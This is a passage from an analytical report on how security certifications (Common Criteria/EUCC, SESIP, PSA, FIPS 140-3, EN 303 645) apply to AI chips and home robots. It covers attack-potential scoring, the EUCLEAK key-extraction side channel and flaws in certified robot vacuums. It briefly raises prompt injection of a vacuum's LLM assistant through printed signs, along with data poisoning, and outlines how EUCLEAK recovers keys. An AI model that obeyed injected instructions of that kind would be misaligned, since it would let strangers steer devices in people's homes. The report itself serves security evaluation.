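For smart cards and similar chips, ENISA scores an attack in two phases: identification, which means developing the attack, and exploitation, which means repeating it on another device with written instructions. The total includes the points for both phases, and the thresholds are higher: 16 for AVA_VAN.1 and 2, 21 for AVA_VAN.3, 25 for AVA_VAN.4 and 31 for AVA_VAN.5.

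As an illustration, the BarraCUDA attack might score 13 for identification, with 5 for taking more than a month, 5 for needing an expert and 3 for specialised equipment. It might score 12 for exploitation, with 6 for taking up to a month, 2 for needing a proficient attacker and 4 for the equipment. The total of 25 is just enough for AVA_VAN.4.

But exploitation normally earns no points if the attacker already has a secret that all the devices share. ENISA's example is a master key, and the same reasoning should apply to a model that is identical on every robot. The score then falls to 13, and the product fails at every level. The general method has no such rule, so it can miss whether a secret gives access to one robot or the whole fleet.

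Equipment prices also affect the score. ENISA generally treats equipment costing up to €10,000 as standard and equipment over €200,000 as bespoke. It lists a voltage-glitching workstation as standard, so the kind of attack that compromised the Tegra X2 gets few points for equipment.

In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026) says that the smart card table handles software attacks poorly. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure chips. He points out that smart cards often contain shared keys and are hard to update, whereas connected devices usually have individual keys and receive regular patches. For connected devices, remote attacks matter more than physical ones.

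Suppose an expert spends more than four months combining four flaws in a trusted execution environment, then publishes a program that anyone can run within an hour. Identification scores 6 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for standard equipment. Exploitation scores 2, for the equipment. The total is 14, so the chip fails at every level. That seems right for an attack that anyone can repeat, but it means almost any working software attack makes a product fail, however hard the attack was to develop. O'Donoghue's group is working on separate ratings for software attacks. It also has to decide how to count AI agents, which can reduce the time and expertise an attacker needs.

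### Three other schemes

Common Criteria is slow and expensive for a cheap connected product. SESIP, which became the European standard EN 17927, adapts it for connected devices and their components. SESIP's five levels correspond to AVA_VAN.1 to 5. Evaluations always consider a remote attacker without physical access, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 17927:2023* (2023). Protection against physical attacks is optional, so a buyer can't tell from the level alone whether evaluators tried voltage glitching.

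PSA Certified evaluates a chip's root of trust. According to PSA Certified (2022), its laboratory evaluation lasts a fixed time and targets software attacks that an attacker can repeat on many devices. This keeps the price predictable, but a complicated chip gets no more time than a simple one.

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles keys. Laboratories mostly check the module against a list of requirements, such as whether it calculates correctly and erases keys when told to. They don't search freely for unknown flaws. Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026, so buyers should check which version a chip company means by "FIPS certified".

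| Scheme and level | Does a laboratory try software attacks? | Does it try physical attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria and EUCC, AVA_VAN.1–5 | Yes, if the security target covers them | Yes, if the security target covers them; routine for secure elements |
| SESIP1 | Hardly; it relies mainly on the maker's own assessment | No |
| SESIP2–5 | Yes | Only if the maker claims protection against them |
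| PSA Certified Level 1 | No; it reviews the maker's answers to a questionnaire | No |
| PSA Certified Level 2 | Yes | No |
| PSA Certified Level 3 | Yes | Yes |
| FIPS 140-3 Level 1 | No, only tests of required functions | No |
| FIPS 140-3 Level 2 | The same | It checks that tampering leaves visible traces |
| FIPS 140-3 Levels 3 and 4 | The same | Yes, against set requirements for tampering, temperature and voltage |

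### Which AI chips have certificates?

ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* lists 112 EUCC certificates, mostly for smart cards, passports and secure elements. None of the first 50 descriptions mentions NVIDIA's Jetson or a chip from Qualcomm, Hailo or Ambarella. Those chips could still have certificates, because other schemes keep their own lists, so a robot maker should ask for a certificate number before relying on a chip's certification.

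The certificates that do exist for chips in or near AI devices usually cover a small security block.

| Product | Certificate | What it covers | Does it cover the accelerator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXP's SN300 secure element with its JCOP software | EUCC high, AVA_VAN.5 | A separate chip for keys and sensitive programs | No |
| NSN4XX2M0 secure element subsystem | EUCC | Only the subsystem's security hardware | No |
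| Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855 | Common Criteria EAL4+, 2019 | The Secure Processing Unit, a protected block inside the phone chip | No |
| Hikvision's iDS-2CD7x cameras | EUCC substantial, AVA_VAN.2 | Management interface, video transmission and security logs | Not mentioned in ENISA's description |

TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025), a Dutch certification body's list, gives the details of the NXP certificate, including the exact software versions covered. The Snapdragon certificate is the easiest to misread. It covers the protected block, which met a standard similar to that of a smart card. The signal processor whose driver the Serbian authorities exploited is a different part of a Snapdragon chip.

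Chip companies have good reasons to certify only a small block of a chip. A secure element has few functions and interfaces, so a laboratory can study it thoroughly in three months. An accelerator has a huge driver, changes often and rarely has any protection against probes. The EU's recommended security profiles reflect this difference, with one for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip and another for trusted execution environments, but none for AI accelerators.

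The Hikvision certificate is unusual because it covers a finished AI device. ENISA's *Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x* (2026) shows that it is valid from 15 May 2026 to 14 May 2031. Zhu's *Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x V5.9.22 Security Target* (2026) lists eight versions of the document over 13 months, six of them written in response to reviewers' comments. The certificate is evidence that the cameras resist basic attackers, the kind behind most camera botnets, but not that they prevent a stranger from fooling the person detector or copying the model.

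### What a robot maker may claim

If the maker of the home robot builds in a secure element certified at AVA_VAN.5, it may advertise that the robot contains this component and name the certificate, version and level. If the robot also keeps its cloud key in the secure element and uses it as the chip company instructs, the maker may say that the certified chip protects the key against copying.

A manufacturer that builds a certified secure element into a robot may not call the robot certified, or say that the robot resists attackers with a high attack potential. A secure element will typically sign a message with its key whenever the main processor requests a signature. An attacker with root access to the robot could therefore use the key without copying it, and the chip's certificate would still be correct.

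The maker can build on the chip's certificate by having a laboratory evaluate the chip and the maker's software together. The laboratory checks whether the software uses the chip as the chip's instructions require, without repeating the chip tests. ENISA estimates that the attack tests at AVA_VAN.5 take one to three person-months. SESIP has a similar arrangement, which GlobalPlatform (2026) promotes as "Certify Once & Reuse Many Times". Reusing a certificate saves money when several robot makers buy the same chip, although each still has to pay for testing its own software.

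A chip's certificate also doesn't establish that the robot complies with the law. An EUCC certificate can support a presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act, but CEN-CENELEC (2025) warns that it may cover only part of the product regulated by the Act. The maker can't claim the presumption until it has addressed the rest.

Buyers can check such claims because ENISA now has to publish the security target with each EUCC certificate. They should compare the security target's boundary, assumptions about physical access and version number with the robot they plan to buy. Advertisements are less helpful. In the opening paragraph of its press release, Hikvision (2026) calls its certificate a world first for security cameras but doesn't mention the assurance level.

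## What does a certificate leave untested?

Even a certificate that covers the right chip, the right version and a strong attacker can miss a serious flaw. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes how to copy secret keys out of security chips from Infineon, one of the biggest makers of secure elements. The flaw had been in Infineon's cryptographic software for about 14 years, and apparently nobody noticed it during about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of the chips at the highest levels.

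### A flaw that survived 80 evaluations

Roche, who works for the French security company NinjaLab, demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer or phone to log in. The YubiKey proves its identity to a website by signing a message. To sign a message with the fingerprint *h*, its chip picks a new random number *k*, derives a public number *r* from it, and calculates

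*s* = *k*⁻¹ × (*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *N*.

Here *d* is the secret key, *N* is a fixed public number, and "mod *N*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *N*. The number *k*⁻¹ gives 1 when multiplied by *k*, mod *N*. Since *h*, *r* and *s* aren't secret, anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can solve the equation for *d*.

Infineon's software calculated *k*⁻¹ with a version of Euclid's algorithm. The algorithm divides one number by another, then divides the second number by the remainder, and continues until the remainder is zero. Starting with 40 and 7, for example, the divisions give 5, 1, 2 and 2, ignoring remainders. Those results and the number 40 are enough to work out the 7. On Infineon's chips, the time a division took depended slightly on its result, and a probe above the chip could detect the difference. Infineon had tried to hide *k* by first multiplying it by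 another random number, but that number was too short to hide it.

An attacker has to open the device, record the chip's emissions for a few minutes, and then run computations for between an hour and a day. NinjaLab's earlier attack on Google's Titan security key, which contained an NXP chip, required about ten hours of access to the key.

Infineon's certificates covered the chip and its cryptographic software and included physical attacks, so their scope doesn't explain why the evaluations missed the flaw. The laboratories could also read the source code, which Roche could not. If the 80 evaluations had been independent attempts, the 3/*n* rule would put each one's chance of finding the flaw below about 4%. They probably weren't independent, because many covered successive versions of the same chips, and evaluators may have concentrated on what had changed. Roche worked on the project on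 and off for two years, whereas an evaluation allows roughly three person-months for attacks on a whole chip.

Roche still recommends using an affected YubiKey over a login method without a secure element. An attacker must get hold of each device and repeat the measurement for each secret in it. The flaw also does not break every product that contains the chip. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that German identity cards are safe, although some use affected Infineon chips.

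Some robots may be more exposed. Roche saw the same timing differences in the Optiga Trust M, an Infineon chip for connected devices, though he didn't extract a key from it. If keys are properly separated, breaking one chip would still give an attacker only one robot.

### Robot vacuums with certificates

DJI's Romo, the vacuum whose server let Azdoufal into nearly 7,000 homes, has several security certificates. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* lists EN 303 645, EN 18031 and the Diamond level of a rating from the testing company UL Solutions. But DJI doesn't say when it received them, so the laboratories may have tested the Romo before or after DJI found the flaw in late January 2026. DroneDJ (2026) reported the certificates on 10 March, when the flaw was already public.

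DJI replied that its own staff had discovered the problem, which also affected some of its power stations, and that it had found no evidence of misused data. It added that the vacuums' connections had always been encrypted. DroneXL (2026) calls this true but irrelevant, because the server itself was sending the data to the wrong person. The first patch was incomplete. Shortly after DJI called the flaw fixed, Azdoufal showed a reporter that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data.

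The order of events is clearer for the Ecovacs X8 Pro Omni. On 1 June 2025, Ecovacs (2025) announced that its X8 family had reached UL's Diamond level, the highest of five. Three months later, two South Korean agencies published the results of testing six robot vacuums against 40 criteria. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Security flaws found in Ecovacs, Dreame robot vacuums*, the X8's app didn't check users' identities well enough, so an outsider might have been able to gain access. Ecovacs' *Security Certification and White Paper* also lists the model under EN 303 645 and the EU radio rules, but without dates.

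The Korean agencies considered abuse unlikely in normal use, and Ecovacs has fixed the flaw. The Dreame X50 Ultra did worse, because outsiders could watch live through its camera. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Top tier’ security?* (2025) reports that the Chinese makers had claimed to comply with EN 303 645. An official at an unnamed certification body defended the certificates, saying the devices met basic European standards and the Korean testing was stricter. That may be true, but the article also quotes advertisements promising "Top-tier security", which most people would take to mean more than a basic standard.

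The evidence about the Ecovacs vacuums hacked in 2024 comes mostly from Giese, one of the researchers who hacked them. He told TechRadar that Ecovacs had paid for certification to an ETSI standard, and that the laboratory should have found several of the flaws. He considers Ecovacs "also a victim". One of his examples is how the company's software handled encrypted connections. An app should check a server's digital certificate before trusting it, or someone on the same network can pretend to be the server. Ecovacs' *Missing TLS Certificate Validation in App* (2024) confirms that parts of its app skipped this check. A tester can find this flaw by offering the app a false certificate, so Giese's criticism seems fair if the test covered the app.

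CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes two more flaws in older models: they had a built-in encryption key and installed updates without checking that the updates were genuine. EN 303 645 has rules against both. It is hard to tell whether these models were certified, because CISA uses names such as "X1 OMNI" and Ecovacs lists its certificates by codes such as "DEX56".

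### Four ways to pass the test and fail in the home

EN 303 645 covers a device and how it interacts with related services, but it isn't a security test of the maker's servers. The Romo could have met the standard despite the flaw in DJI's server. A laboratory can also test the server if the maker pays for it. Ecovacs, for instance, lists a separate privacy certificate for its app and server. The Cyber Resilience Act should narrow this gap because it also covers cloud services that the product needs. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding advice, published on 27 July 2026, on which cloud services the Act covers.

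A laboratory tests one version of a device's software, and the next update may change it. Security advisories specify software versions. For example, an entry at GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists the fixed firmware as 1.93.0 for the Ecovacs T30 Omni and 1.95.0 for the T30S. Ecovacs' list of certificates names the models but no firmware versions, so an owner can't tell from it whether a certificate applies to the software now on the robot.

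The certified version of a product may lack the latest security fixes. Infineon had a working fix for EUCLEAK by 26 July 2024, but as far as Roche knew, the fix had not passed an evaluation when he published on 3 September. For a few weeks at least, a buyer who insisted on certified software would have got the flawed version.

A certified AI device may be retrained without needing a new assessment. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a new assessment can be required after a "substantial modification", which is a change that affects the product's compliance or intended purpose. Teaching a robot vacuum to pick up objects would probably qualify, but retraining its model to recognize more kinds of furniture might not, even if this changes every weight and makes the robot easier to fool.

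Many consumer schemes barely cover attackers who open the device. The Korean agencies did consider such attackers and found relatively weak hardware protection in the Ecovacs and Dreame vacuums. They also found inadequate firmware settings in all six products, including those from Samsung and LG, according to Asia Business Daily's *Security Vulnerabilities Found in Cameras of Chinese Robot Vacuums*.

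Testing that leaves out physical access can miss attacks even on a vacuum that stays indoors, because an attacker can buy one and open it, as the Shark researcher did. Makers can also be wrong about which attacks need physical access. In August 2024 Ecovacs told TechCrunch that the flaws Giese and Luedtke had found required it. Giese replied that for one of them, an attacker needed only a phone within Bluetooth range. Assumptions about how much skill an attacker needs also go out of date. Fortune reports that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers.

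The Ecovacs X8 has a voice assistant based on a large language model. Ecovacs praises the assistant in its announcement of the Diamond rating but mentions no test of how it responds when a stranger talks to it. EN 303 645 has no such test either, so a robot could meet every requirement in the standard and still obey instructions on a printed sign. Nobody is known to have hijacked an X8 in this way.

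### Standards for the model

ETSI has tried to fill this last gap with EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). In its announcement, ETSI (2026) names data poisoning among the threats that ordinary software standards don't address. The standard builds on a 2025 specification that UKAuthority describes as 13 principles with 72 more detailed points, covering an AI system from design to end of life.

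EN 304 223 requires developers to assess threats, keep track of their models and data, and test security before release, but it doesn't specify how many hostile signs a tester should show a robot or how many may succeed. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation connected with the standard, so meeting it doesn't give a presumption of conformity with EU law.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for high-risk AI systems. These include AI safety components in products that need an outside assessment, and systems for certain listed uses, such as recognizing faces at a distance. An ordinary robot vacuum isn't high-risk. The article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where relevant, the maker must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered models, inputs designed to fool the model, and attacks on confidentiality.

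The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a reform the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

A maker can use its work on the Cyber Resilience Act to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The law treats a high-risk product as compliant if three conditions hold:

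1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements.
2. The maker's procedures for handling flaws meet them too.
3. The declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Because of the third condition, a maker can't just secure the Bluetooth connection and ignore the model. The maker still has to show accuracy and robustness separately. The same weakness in the model may cause a camera to miss a person because of an attacker's printed pattern, which is a cybersecurity problem, or because of rain, which is a robustness problem.

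European standards bodies are drafting more specific rules for Article 15, including prEN 18282 on AI cybersecurity. ISO, the international standards organization, has several related documents. None of the texts in the table sets a maximum success rate for attacks on a robot's model.

| Text | What it asks for | Test with a fixed pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Documented security work throughout the system's life, including testing | No |
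| AI Act, Article 15 | Measures suited to the risks | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A risk assessment, and protection that fits it | No, not for attacks on the model |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Security measures for high-risk AI systems | Unlikely, since it has to cover very different products |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Nothing binding; it gives guidance on threats to AI systems | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI, which an auditor can certify | No; the audit covers the organization |
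| ISO/IEC 24029 | Methods for measuring how robust a neural network is | No; the user decides what is good enough |

Their caution is understandable, because any model will fail on some inputs, so a test can't simply check whether a flaw exists, as it can with a shared password. A pass mark would have to specify the attacks, how many attempts the attacker gets and what harm counts as a failure, and a better attack next year could make the result worthless. But if every maker sets its own pass mark, two robots with the same certificate may differ greatly in how easily a stranger can steer them. A standard for one type of product, such as a home robot with an arm, could probably set a useful limit on forbidden movements much sooner than a standard for all AI.

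### Does certification work?

The best argument for certification is that it can remove easy attacks that work on many devices at once. Most of the malicious cases described earlier relied on weak passwords, missing checks or old software, and a laboratory can test for all of these in days. It is also encouraging that EUCLEAK, an attack on certified secure elements, requires opening each device, whereas UniPwn worked on any affected Unitree robot within Bluetooth range. But secure elements are much simpler than robots, so they would probably be harder to attack even without certificates.

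There is less evidence that laws requiring basic security have reduced the number of hijacked devices. Large botnets were still operating in March 2026, almost two years after Britain banned shared default passwords. That doesn't show the ban failed, since it applies in one country and old devices stay in use for years.

Certification can also make companies repair their products. After the Korean tests, all six makers submitted plans for improvement. These were published tests rather than certificates, so embarrassment may have prompted the plans as much as the standard did. The Cyber Resilience Act's minimum of five years of updates could do more, but nobody can measure its effect before December 2027. Some products can't benefit from updates, such as YubiKeys sold with firmware older than 5.7, which will keep the EUCLEAK flaw because their firmware can't be changed.

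A maker that signs a false declaration of conformity can be fined, and an injured owner may have a stronger claim for compensation. A new EU directive on product liability covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider security requirements when deciding whether a product was defective, and they presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive covers injuries and damaged property, but it may not compensate someone who was only watched through a camera.

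Roche calls high-level evaluations "tedious and extremely time consuming", and says the delays leave makers selling chips that look outdated. Yubico got around the problem by replacing Infineon's cryptographic software with its own on 6 May 2024, 17 days after Roche's report, but it could move that quickly only because it was already making the change. A small robotics company would find the fee and the wait harder to bear, and might get more from spending the money on a skilled tester who doesn't follow a checklist.

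Companies can also hold certificates that have little to do with a particular robot. Ecovacs displays one for ISO 27001, which covers how the company manages information security in its development, manufacturing and services. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the X8's app checks who is using it. The Korea Consumer Agency said the Chinese makers had failed to keep up the updates and data protection that EN 303 645 requires, which suggests that some of them treated compliance as finished once they were certified.

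Certificates plausibly give buyers false assurance, but the effect is hard to measure. The advertisements show that makers expect certificates to sell vacuums, but not that buyers then take more risks, such as leaving the camera on in a bedroom.

*sec-certs* (2023) comes closest to a statistical answer. It used software to match every Common Criteria certificate with the known flaws in the US vulnerability database, and found that some of the scheme's security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe flaws. The evidence for certification is modest, because the study compares certified products only with one another, and companies that choose a demanding evaluation may be more careful anyway. The number of known flaws also depends on where researchers look. For example, a count made before September 2024 would have missed the EUCLEAK flaw in Infineon's chips.

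Authorities could test certificates more directly by buying certified robots in shops, having a second laboratory attack them, and publishing the results with the name of the laboratory that certified each robot. The Korean agencies did most of this for six vacuums but did not name the certifying laboratories. The maker normally chooses and pays the laboratory, so a strict laboratory risks losing customers to a lenient one. Publishing failures with the certifying laboratory's name would make it risky to be lenient too.
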